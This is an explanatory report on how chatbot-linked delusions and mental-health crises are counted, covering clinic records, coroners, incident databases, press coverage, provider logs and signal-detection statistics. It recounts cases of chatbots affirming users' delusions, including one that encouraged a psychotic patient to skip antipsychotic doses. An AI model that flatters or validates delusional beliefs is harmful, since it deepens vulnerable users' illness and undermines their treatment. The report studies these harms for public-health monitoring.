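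Only 126 of the 54,000 Danish patients (0.23%) had a note mentioning a chatbot. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study from a German university clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people had used chatbots for their mental health. Those surveys covered the general public or existing chatbot users in other countries, so they don't give a rate for Danish patients. But even if only 5% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, fewer than one in twenty of those users would have had a note mentioning one.

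*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) shows how easily a clinic can miss a case. A 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis had improved little after six weeks on an antipsychotic, and his parents had noticed him becoming secretive. A peer-support worker who got on well with him learned that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot had agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. Until then, his doctors could reasonably have concluded that the drug was not working.

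*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of chatbot use by psychiatric patients, points out that patients may also admit to using a chatbot without revealing what they told it. A note of "uses ChatGPT" could refer to conversations about recipes or about a secret mission. In the Vanderbilt study, some of the 28 patients with delusions about AI may have been heavy users whom nobody had asked about their use. If all 28 were, the number of cases would double.

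Diagnostic codes don't identify these cases, because "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. The 28 Vanderbilt patients had seven primary diagnoses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and unspecified psychosis, and a researcher couldn't learn from any of them that a chatbot was involved. The records also leave out everyone who never sought treatment. Allan Brooks, the Canadian recruiter who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, would appear in a search like this only if he had gone to a clinic and told someone there about ChatGPT.

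Because of these gaps, both teams probably missed cases that involved a chatbot. The number of cases in which a chatbot caused harm is less certain. It could be lower than the published counts, because the researchers relied on doctors' notes, and a doctor who has just read about "AI psychosis" may be too ready to blame a chatbot.

### Why the records cannot prove cause

Karthik Sarma, one of Ms A's doctors, compares heavy chatbot use to a patient's habit of taking a lot of showers when becoming manic. "The showers are a symptom of mania, but the showers aren't causing the mania," he told López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

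Neither record search could show whether chatbot use was a symptom or a cause of patients getting worse, because neither compared chatbot users with similar patients who did not use one. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to record chatbot use before anyone got worse. Suppose a clinic asked 1,000 stable patients about their chatbot use and followed them for a year. If 20% of the heavy users relapsed and 10% of the others did, the difference would be worth investigating. Heavy users might still have been sleeping worse or already becoming ill when the clinic asked, so the researchers would also need to measure sleep and early symptoms.

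### A question, a code and a copy of the conversation

The simplest improvement would be to ask every patient about AI use. Bergson and colleagues consider such routine questions justified, and Sheffield would have psychiatrists ask how much and in what way patients use AI, then check again regularly. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas suggest asking about hours of daily use, secrecy and reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. These questions do not require insight, since a patient who would deny that a chatbot has harmed him may still willingly say how many hours he spends using it.

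A new question would also make case counts harder to compare over time. If a clinic finds three cases in the year before it starts asking and 12 in the year after, the harm has not necessarily become four times as common. Doctors should therefore record that they asked, even when the answer is no. Researchers could then calculate a rate among the patients who were asked and use those who answered no as the comparison group that the existing studies lack.

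With a code in the record, researchers would not have to guess at misspellings. The code would work best if it recorded heavy chatbot use around the time of an illness, without requiring the doctor to decide whether the chatbot was to blame. Codes would still miss some cases, just as English hospital records missed some drug reactions.

Conversation logs could show the most about what happened, as they did for Ms A. UCSF and Stanford University announced plans in early 2026 to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Sarma hopes to find patterns that appear before a crisis. Even a complete transcript of one chat can lack context from others. Shah and Morrin saw no sign that their patient had asked ChatGPT to be so supportive, but he might have done so in another chat they did not have.

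Treatment can also destroy evidence. The plan that Palaniyappan and Krishnadas agreed with their patient included deleting his chat history and switching off the chatbot's memory. That made sense for his recovery, but a clinic could first ask for the patient's consent to save a copy. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard calls for more published cases, written by clinicians with their patients' consent. An acutely ill patient may not be able to give valid consent, so the clinic may have to ask again after recovery.

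### Why clinicians stay silent

A doctor who has recognised a possible case may still not report it. William Inman, who helped set up the Yellow Card scheme, listed reasons why doctors fail to report drug reactions: they trust that drugs on the market are safe, fear lawsuits, feel guilty about having prescribed the drug, want to save their cases for a publication, do not know how to report, hesitate to report a mere suspicion, or never get round to reporting.

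Most of these reasons apply to chatbots, though guilt should matter less because the doctor did not prescribe the chatbot, and hesitation probably matters more. A psychiatrist sees psychosis every week, usually with a family history, drug use or lost sleep to explain it, and may feel foolish blaming an app. It is also unclear where to send the report, because the Yellow Card scheme covers AI that counts as a medical device, and a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't one. Doctors may also worry about confidentiality. Publishing the case avoids some of these problems, but it takes months and suits only the few cases with enough detail to interest a journal.

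### What coroners can add

Coroners in England and Wales can investigate a death even if no one has suspected a product. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, a coroner who identifies a risk of further deaths has a legal duty to write to a person or organisation that may have the power to reduce it. The recipient has 56 days to reply, and the Chief Coroner publishes most of the reports and responses.

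Coroners' duty to report risks is useful when the cause of a harm is uncertain. The judiciary's *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (2022) explains that a coroner can report a risk even if it did not contribute to the death under investigation. A coroner could therefore write to a chatbot's provider about dangerous replies without deciding whether they led to the death. But coroners cannot recommend particular remedies, and they would not hear about the many people who have delusions and survive.

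Coroners do not always use this power. Patient Safety Learning's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* reproduces a news report on the inquest of a 16-year-old boy who asked the chatbot about suicide hours before he died in May 2025. Police had found the exchanges, and the coroner expressed concern about AI but felt unable to act.

Finding the evidence can also depend on luck. In *Leo Barber*, an assistant coroner's report on another child's suicide, Gritt (2025) raised concerns with Google about a website, not a chatbot. Investigators could trace the boy's online activity only because his parents had his usernames and passwords, and many parents do not know their teenager's ChatGPT password.

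## What do AI incident databases and press reports capture?

Hospital notes and inquest files rarely become public, so most people learn about chatbot-associated delusions from news stories. Two large public incident databases of AI-related harms draw mainly on these stories. They preserve accounts that would otherwise be scattered across hundreds of websites, but the number of entries is a poor estimate of the number of people harmed.

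### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a news story or other public document, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm implicating an AI system. As with adverse drug event reports, nobody has to show that the product caused the harm.

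Each incident has a number, and editors file later stories about the same event under that number. The database held about 750 incidents in 2024, and its incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026.

Popular chatbots create a problem for this system because they can fail thousands of people in much the same way. The editors therefore list similar cases as "variants" of the first. But a variant must involve the same AI system, similar harms and the same causes as the original incident, and an editor can't establish the cause of a delusion from a news story.

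The dates on which editors add incidents can also be misleading. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, 11 of them about chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks. At least two of the 11 involved alleged delusions, and both dated from early 2025. Atherton, who edits the database, warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what he was researching. For example, after reports of faked election videos in Kosovo, he searched older local news and added a group of Kosovo entries.

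### The OECD monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which had about 19,500 entries in early December 2026. Many are hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not. Entries for 1 December included a forecast that advanced AI might destroy global asset values and a plan to put a data centre in orbit.

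The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how a news story becomes an entry. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the entry gets the most common label. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles. Software then finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether to merge the new one with any of them.

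The OECD does not independently verify the stories. It adds articles to an entry for only four days, and it warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A user who gives an interview in August and sues the provider in November may therefore appear twice.

Four of the monitor's entries on chatbots and delusions describe dozens of people, one person, 19 people and nobody at all:

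- OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* covers dozens of patients whom doctors had described.
- OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) covers Allan Brooks, the recruiter with the mathematical discovery.
- OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) covers the 19 people whose chat logs researchers analysed, some of whom may also appear in other entries.
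- OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) covers an experiment in which researchers simulated psychosis, with no real patient.

The machine-written explanation for the experiment nevertheless states that the use of xAI's chatbot Grok "has directly led to harm".

The first of these entries also shows how one news story can appear as several articles. It lists articles in Chinese, Serbian and Spanish from late December 2025, several with headlines citing the same Wall Street Journal report. The software also picked up an article about a job vacancy at OpenAI and a guide to using apps inside ChatGPT. One Spanish headline mentions a "possible link" between chatbots and psychosis, but according to a model-generated note on another article, doctors' observations "establish a causal link".

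### From a former wife to a database record

A case can lose much of its detail when it is entered in a database. In Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025), a mother of two says her former husband called ChatGPT "Mama", dressed in robes, posted about being the messiah of a new AI religion and had AI-generated spiritual symbols tattooed on his body. The AI Incident Database's editors attached the article to *Incident 1106*, along with two other Futurism articles and one from The New York Times.

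| Detail | Futurism's story | Incident 1106 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | An unnamed woman's former husband | No separate mention; "ChatGPT users" are among those harmed |
| Product | ChatGPT, with no version | GPT-4o, GPT-4, ChatGPT, Copilot and "therapy chatbots", for all the cases together |
| Dates | None for his episode | 13 June 2025, for all the cases together |
| Medical history | None for him | None in the summary |
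| Confirmation | Screenshots from some families, but no medical records | "Allegedly" and "reportedly" |

Most of this information was missing before the case reached the database. The woman may have known when her former husband stopped sleeping or whether he had been ill before, but the published story doesn't include either detail. Futurism also offered its sources anonymity, which probably encouraged families to talk but prevents an analyst from checking whether the same man appears in another collection, such as the Human Line Project's.

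Merging the cases into one incident removed more information. The summary of Incident 1106 names Alexander Taylor, the Florida man whom police shot dead in April 2025, but the incident is dated June, so anyone who counts incidents by date will place his death in the wrong month. The summary does not mention his bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, which other coverage reports.

The database's categories simplify the accounts further. One woman told Futurism that ChatGPT "wasn't the only factor" in her former partner's breakdown, though she thought it had made things worse. In the record, the field for what the reports present as the main cause was filled in by machine and contains only "AI". That field comes from a classification scheme developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight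 language models' classifications of incidents with those of two expert reviewers.

### What 71 news articles left out

Chung, Bernier and Hudon's review, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (JMIR Mental Health, 2026), shows that press coverage often lacks clinical detail. The researchers searched Google News for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI companion" combined with "psychosis", "suicide" or "delusion". They screened the first 100 results of each search and kept articles in English or French that described a specific case. Of the 214 articles they screened, 71 qualified, covering 36 cases. Two people coded every article, but the team did not check any case against medical or court records.

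The search went back to November 2022, but all 71 articles appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. The sample therefore leaves out the Futurism story and the first reports about Brooks. Perhaps Google News ranked recent articles higher, so older ones fell outside the first 100 results.

Among the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 concerned a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital stay. The review's abstract calls these "cases", but there were only 36 cases, so the figures must count articles. Newspapers cover some cases far more than others, so article counts can misrepresent how common each outcome was. If ten newspapers reported the same suicide and one reported a hospital stay, 91% of the articles but only half of the cases would concern a suicide. The review also had no separate outcome category for delusions, so a person with delusions who stayed out of hospital and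 did not self-harm would count as "other harm".

Forty-five of 61 articles mainly blamed the chatbot's behaviour, and eight blamed the company or its design choices. The published results don't show how often these claims came from a relative, a lawyer, a doctor or the journalist, but many probably began with families and their lawyers, since at least 42 of the 71 articles mentioned a lawsuit. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of 61 articles, family testimony in eight, legal complaints in seven, and a police or medical report in one.

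The articles described causes fairly cautiously, although Chung and colleagues had expected many to claim more than their evidence supported. Of 61 articles, 33 used "alleged", 14 used "contributed to" and five used "caused". But just four of all 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation for what had happened.

Missing clinical details make such an explanation hard to rule out. Thirty-eight articles gave no information about the person's mental health history, and the coders left that field blank for another nine. Of 61 articles, 32 did not make clear how long the person had been using the chatbot, and 25 did not show how soon the harm followed. An assessor using the WHO-UMC grades would have to class many of these accounts as having too little information.

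### Testing press counts against collision reports

Even incomplete stories might be useful for tracking trends if their number rose and fell with the number of harms. Nobody can yet check this for delusions, but researchers can for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report each collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports.

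Abraham and colleagues first calculated the correlation (*r*) between the two monthly counts. A value of 1 would mean that the counts rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.123, so one count accounts for only about 1.5% of the monthly variation in the other (*r*² ≈ 0.015). Because press coverage can lag behind events, they also shifted the counts by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at two months, was only 0.199 and was not statistically significant.

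They then used the level and trend of each count to assign every month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by luck, and the team estimated that chance alone would produce 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the sources achieved:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

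A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Over half of the months could not match because the database had no incidents for them while California had at least one collision. The paper counts 85 months in a period that contains only 74, so the exact figures may need correcting.

The two sources moved in opposite directions when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, the average level of incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the change was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to press coverage.

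The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database. Its entries come from around the world and include Teslas with a human driver supervising, whereas the official reports cover only California's test programme and include bumps too minor for newspapers to report. Even a complete record of newsworthy incidents would not have closely matched the official reports.

The values of 0.123 and 0.062 therefore don't apply to psychiatric harm. They also don't show whether press-based counts of delusions are too high or too low, since two counts can differ in size and still rise and fall together. But the main reason for the mismatch, that journalists choose stories for their news value, applies to chatbots too. Delusions may be harder for the press to track than collisions. A collision happens at a known time and usually leaves a damaged car, whereas a delusion can develop over weeks in someone who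 sees nothing wrong. A rise in chatbot entries might reflect more harm, more users, a new lawsuit or a surge of reports after publicity.

Self-driving car incidents can be measured against miles driven, but chatbots have no comparable denominator. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database's monthly count of self-driving incidents was roughly flat, while the rate per million miles in California appeared to fall. That decline was not statistically significant, but testing for it required mileage data.

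Information from a database can also return to the press looking like new research. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog said that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues report that four days later a Guardian headline attributed a similar finding to a "study". A reader who saw both might mistake the second for independent confirmation.

### Why the databases are still useful

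Abraham's team, which includes AI Incident Database founder Sean McGregor, wants to keep such databases but argues that experts should read the entries and combine them with other knowledge. Using only the database's entries, the team identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023 as the turning points. They already knew the industry's history, so this is weaker evidence than a blind test, but it suggests that individual entries can be informative when monthly totals are not.

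The databases are also open. Anyone can download the whole AI Incident Database, and its public tools show which outlets supplied the reports and how long each incident took to reach the press. Outsiders can therefore look for the biases that make its totals unreliable, but they can't examine a provider's conversation logs in the same way.

Incident databases and press reports can also be fast. The OECD monitor processes events within one to four days. In the AI Incident Database, the median delay for deepfake incidents since 2021 was one day, but the average for self-driving cars was 170 days. Cases involving delusions may take longer to appear, because a family has to recognise what happened and then decide to speak publicly.

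Both databases can record harms linked to any chatbot, whereas the Yellow Card scheme covers AI products only if they are medical devices. The databases also keep accounts that might otherwise never reach anyone able to investigate. One mother told Futurism that she had tried to contact OpenAI through its app about her son's crisis and received no response. Her account is in the article attached to Incident 1106, where researchers can find it.

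Journalists would probably not cover Martin, the surveyor, if he recovered quietly and never sued. But the AI Incident Database accepts variants that have not appeared in the press, so his sister could submit his case under Incident 1106. Her submission would be more useful than most of the stories already there if it included the chatbot's version, the date his sleep changed and his uncle's bipolar disorder.

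## What can AI companies see in their own conversation logs?

Martin's sister could describe his lost sleep to an incident database, but she could not supply the thousands of messages he exchanged with the chatbot. The provider already has those messages, so it can look for delusions among users who would never report having one.

Logs can also contain what a person has hidden from everyone else. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Her therapist did not know she was suicidal, and her parents and best friend did not know how bad things were, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Months later the friend found a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages on her laptop with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Rottenberg knew she was suffering and hid it, so she did not lack insight, but no relative or doctor could have reported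 what was in that conversation.

Unlike other sources, providers also know roughly how many people use a product, how much they use it, and which version they use, so they have the denominator needed to calculate rates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but neither that count nor the Human Line Project's shows how common such crises are.

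### OpenAI's weekly estimates

At first, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations only for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a team under Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, analysed a statistical sample of conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported the results that October, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

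| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One user can show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count some users more than once. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

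To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation and had outside experts review them. Its post does not give the sample size, a margin of error or how often the method misclassified people. The company calls the analysis initial and warns that the estimates "may change materially". It adds that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the result when conversations are this rare.

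Nobody interviewed these users, so it is unclear how many of the 560,000 were ill. It is also unclear how many ChatGPT harmed, since some of any 800 million people will be psychotic or manic in a given week. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That range is consistent with the 0.07%, because most people who are prone to delusions are not having one in any given week.

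The weekly figure is also hard to convert into a yearly one. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. The true number depends on how long the signs last, which the post does not report.

Later figures are scarce. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) mentions more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimates. NPR multiplied that total by the old 0.15% to estimate that 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent. This assumes that the rate stayed the same while ChatGPT gained 100 million users and OpenAI changed its models. The 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found for Claude is not comparable because it is a share of conversations, not users.

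### Why most flagged users would be false alarms

OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where a very accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 7 in every 10,000 users have psychosis or mania, and that an automated classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). These accuracy figures are invented, and a classifier that achieved them would be impressive.

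| Per 10,000 users | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With psychosis or mania | 6.3 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Without | 99.9 | 9,893.1 | 9,993 |
| All users | 106.2 | 9,893.8 | 10,000 |

Only 6.3 of the 106.2 flagged users, or about 6%, are true cases. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of unaffected users, but there are so many unaffected users that false positives outnumber true cases by about sixteen to one.

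A company that counted every flag as a case would report fifteen times the true number. The classifier in the example would flag about 1% of users even if nobody were ill, so OpenAI must have used one with far fewer false alarms or corrected for them.

An analyst can correct the count by subtracting the expected false alarms and then allowing for the cases the classifier missed, but the result is accurate only if the specificity is known almost exactly. With 106.2 flags per 10,000 users, an analyst who believes the specificity is 99% will calculate 7 true cases. One who believes it is 99.05% will calculate 12.6, and one who believes it is 98.95% will calculate 1.4. To estimate the specificity that precisely, clinicians would have to check about 150,000 unaffected users.

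False alarms can also hide a rise in true cases. If a bad update doubled true cases from 7 to 14 per 10,000, flags would rise only from 106 to 112, or about 6%. A rise that small could easily have a harmless cause, such as users discussing a popular film about telepathy with the chatbot.

Contacting flagged users is riskier than counting them. Among 800 million users, the example classifier would flag about 8.5 million a week, of whom 8 million would have neither psychosis nor mania. These false positives might include novelists, people with unusual religious beliefs and worried relatives describing someone else's delusions. The classifier would also miss 56,000 people who were ill.

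How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the company does when a conversation is flagged. On Claude, a small AI model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and triggers a banner with helpline details. Anthropic says that the model also flags fictional scenarios about suicide. A novelist who gets the banner by mistake can ignore it, but the same mistake would do much more harm if the company called the novelist's family.

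Human reviewers can remove many false alarms, but not all. If they confirmed 90% of the true cases in the example and wrongly confirmed 20% of the others, only 22% of the users they confirmed would be true cases. At five minutes per user, the reviews would require about 17,700 full-time staff. OpenAI's actual team is tiny and cannot keep up with the disturbing material, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Leaked documents described in Cox (2026), *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, show that OpenAI also has people read users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve its models. Whether a company may lawfully search the same chats for signs of illness is a separate question.

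### What the logs leave out

A conversation log doesn't show what happens to a user after they stop chatting. Someone who stops after six weeks of expressing grandiose ideas may have recovered, gone into hospital, died or switched to another chatbot, and the provider's records would look the same in each case.

Researchers can learn about outcomes only by asking people. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes, though their distress may have come before their heavy use.

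A delusion can also grow across dozens of conversations, none of which looks alarming alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs so that ChatGPT can respond more carefully in later chats. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That may be accurate enough to make a chatbot more cautious, but an investigator would still want the original messages.

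Those messages may no longer exist. OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time, Anthropic does the same with ordinary Claude conversations, and users can delete their own chats. Keeping every conversation for years would solve this, but it would also create a vast store of private material that someone could steal or misuse.

Martin might also use one chatbot at work and another at night. Each provider would then have only some of his conversations and might count him as a light user. Several people may also share one device. In an FTC complaint published by Gizmodo, a mother in Salt Lake City reported her son's delusions and said she had come across ChatGPT on her own computer, which he had been using.

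### Can outsiders check the figures?

OpenAI chose the definitions, drew the sample and published the results for its own product. It also estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. That figure measures replies against OpenAI's own standard, so it does not show that fewer users became ill. The clinicians OpenAI recruited agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

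The company also has a commercial interest in heavy use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the month the estimates came out, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. This is not evidence that the estimates are wrong, and OpenAI published them even though they were sure to alarm people. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

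Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that gave outside researchers some access to data on Claude's use. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions about Claude users. Claude answered the questions for about 250,000 conversations per team and sorted the answers into categories. The researchers received descriptions of the categories and the share of conversations in each, but never the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not stop a team from publishing an embarrassing result.

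None of the three teams studied delusions, but another team could. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, 250,000 conversations would include about 190 with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. Some of these might disappear from the results because the system drops any category with too few conversations or accounts.

The method can also exaggerate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Claude's descriptions also sometimes "assume the worst". Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", but the researchers cannot read the conversations to check whether Claude used it correctly. No team could have followed Martin from his first spreadsheet to the bank vaults either, because each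 study drew a fresh sample.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI also uses its monitoring to alert people close to a user. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, and Consumer Reports says that they then receive an alert if the teenager shows warning signs of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a version for adults in May 2026. It works as follows:

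1. The user opens the settings and names one adult, such as a friend or relative.
2. That person has a week to accept the invitation. If they don't, the feature stays off.
3. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. When they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
4. Trained reviewers assess the situation, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target.
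5. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. It includes no details or transcript of the chat.

OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, is narrower and refers only to suicide. It also says the feature does not work on business or education accounts.

The design limits the damage from false alarms because everyone involved has agreed in advance, a person reviews each case, and the contact only has to ask how a friend is doing. But the feature would not have helped Martin, who talked about prime numbers and never about suicide. Even if it covered delusions, he would have had to choose his sister as his contact before he became ill. He could also have removed her at any time, including the day she first told him the pattern was not real.

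Many users may never learn that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee checked with her editor and several other users, and none had received a notice about it. A colleague then opened a new account, and the sign-up process did not mention the feature. When asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first suggested that the user was thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee insisted.

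A few journalists ran this test informally, and OpenAI told them the feature did not yet work in voice mode. The company also said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to people who type about suicidal thoughts. OpenAI called adoption "good" but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that offering the feature to all users before an emergency would be ideal. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the set-up steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset.

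### Can a relative contact the company?

Through Trusted Contact, OpenAI alerts a user's relative or friend, but its descriptions of the feature do not mention asking that person what they found. If OpenAI sent a follow-up question and 1,000 contacts reported whether the alert was right and what happened next, it could estimate its false alarm rate and learn about outcomes missing from its logs.

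OpenAI's other channels are mainly for reporting content. According to OpenAI's help page on reporting, a user presses thumbs-down under a message and selects "Safety or Legal concern". Martin's sister would need his phone to do this, and the complaint would come from his account. She could also use a web form to report a conversation he had shared through a public link. A separate form takes complaints from British users who believe the company is breaking the Online Safety Act. None of these routes is designed for a relative who has seen worrying changes in another adult but has no particular message to report.

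Anthropic gives an email address for feedback on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and delusions. A relative could write to it, but Anthropic does not say there whether it counts such messages or checks them against the user's conversations. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published instructions describe a channel that both invites and counts concerns about another adult's use. The mother in Salt Lake City told the FTC that she could not find a phone number for OpenAI. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Character.AI and xAI may have different arrangements.

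Relatives' reports could make the logs much more informative, because the people they worry about are far more likely to be ill than the average user. Suppose relatives reported 1,000 users, 300 of whom had psychosis or mania. The classifier that was right about only 6% of the users it flagged would flag 270 of the 300 and 7 of the other 700, so about 97% of its flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because relatives tend to report people who say strange things, and those are the people a classifier is most likely to misjudge. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the 700 instead of 1%, 79% of its flags would still be correct. The provider would also have to find the right account, so the sister would need to know which email address Martin signed up with.

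## How is a signal found among thousands of reports?

Suppose Martin's sister sends her report to a database of 9,000 reports about chatbots, most of them about wrong answers, lost files and subscription charges. Somebody reading the reports might notice a few strange stories about secret discoveries, but could not easily tell whether those stories came up more often with one chatbot than with the rest. Drug regulators answer this kind of question with disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. Analysts can run the test without knowing how many people use each product, but because it leaves that number out, it can't measure anyone's risk.

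Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance signal detection methods help detect drug safety issues earlier* reports that in an EMA evaluation, statistical screening of the European database EudraVigilance found about 54% of important safety issues earlier than routine work did.

### The two-by-two table

The analyst sorts every report into one of four cells. The figures here are invented.

| | Delusions | Other events | Total |
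|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot X | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | c = 40 | d = 7,960 | 8,000 |
| Total | 70 | 8,930 | 9,000 |

For chatbot X, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which was 277.6 for dopamine agonists and compulsive behaviour, is:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (40 ÷ 8,000) = 6

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares delusion reports with other reports instead of with all reports:

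ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (40 ÷ 7,960) = 6.15

The two results are close whenever the harm makes up a small part of the reports. The information component (IC) starts from the number of delusion reports that X would have if its share matched that of the whole database. This expected count, E, is 1,000 × 70 ÷ 9,000, or about 7.8. *Molecular basis of mood and cognitive adverse events*, a study of drug reports, takes its version of the formula from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre:

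IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)] = log₂(30.5 ÷ 8.28) = 1.88

An IC of 0 means that X has as many delusion reports as expected, 1 means about twice as many, and 2 means about four times as many. X has nearly four times as many rather than six, mainly because the expected number is calculated from a database that includes X's own 30 reports.

None of the AI collections described so far can fill all four cells. Seven of the 200 complaints about ChatGPT that WIRED obtained from the FTC alleged delusions or similar crises, so *a* is 7 and *b* is 193. But WIRED asked only about ChatGPT, which leaves *c* and *d* unknown. The Human Line Project collects reports of crises, so it has almost nothing for *b* or *d*. Dai and colleagues point out that the public incident databases allow little more than a rough tally of news events. The calculation depends on complaints about matters such as billing, even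 though they may seem useless to a safety analyst.

### Small counts and thresholds

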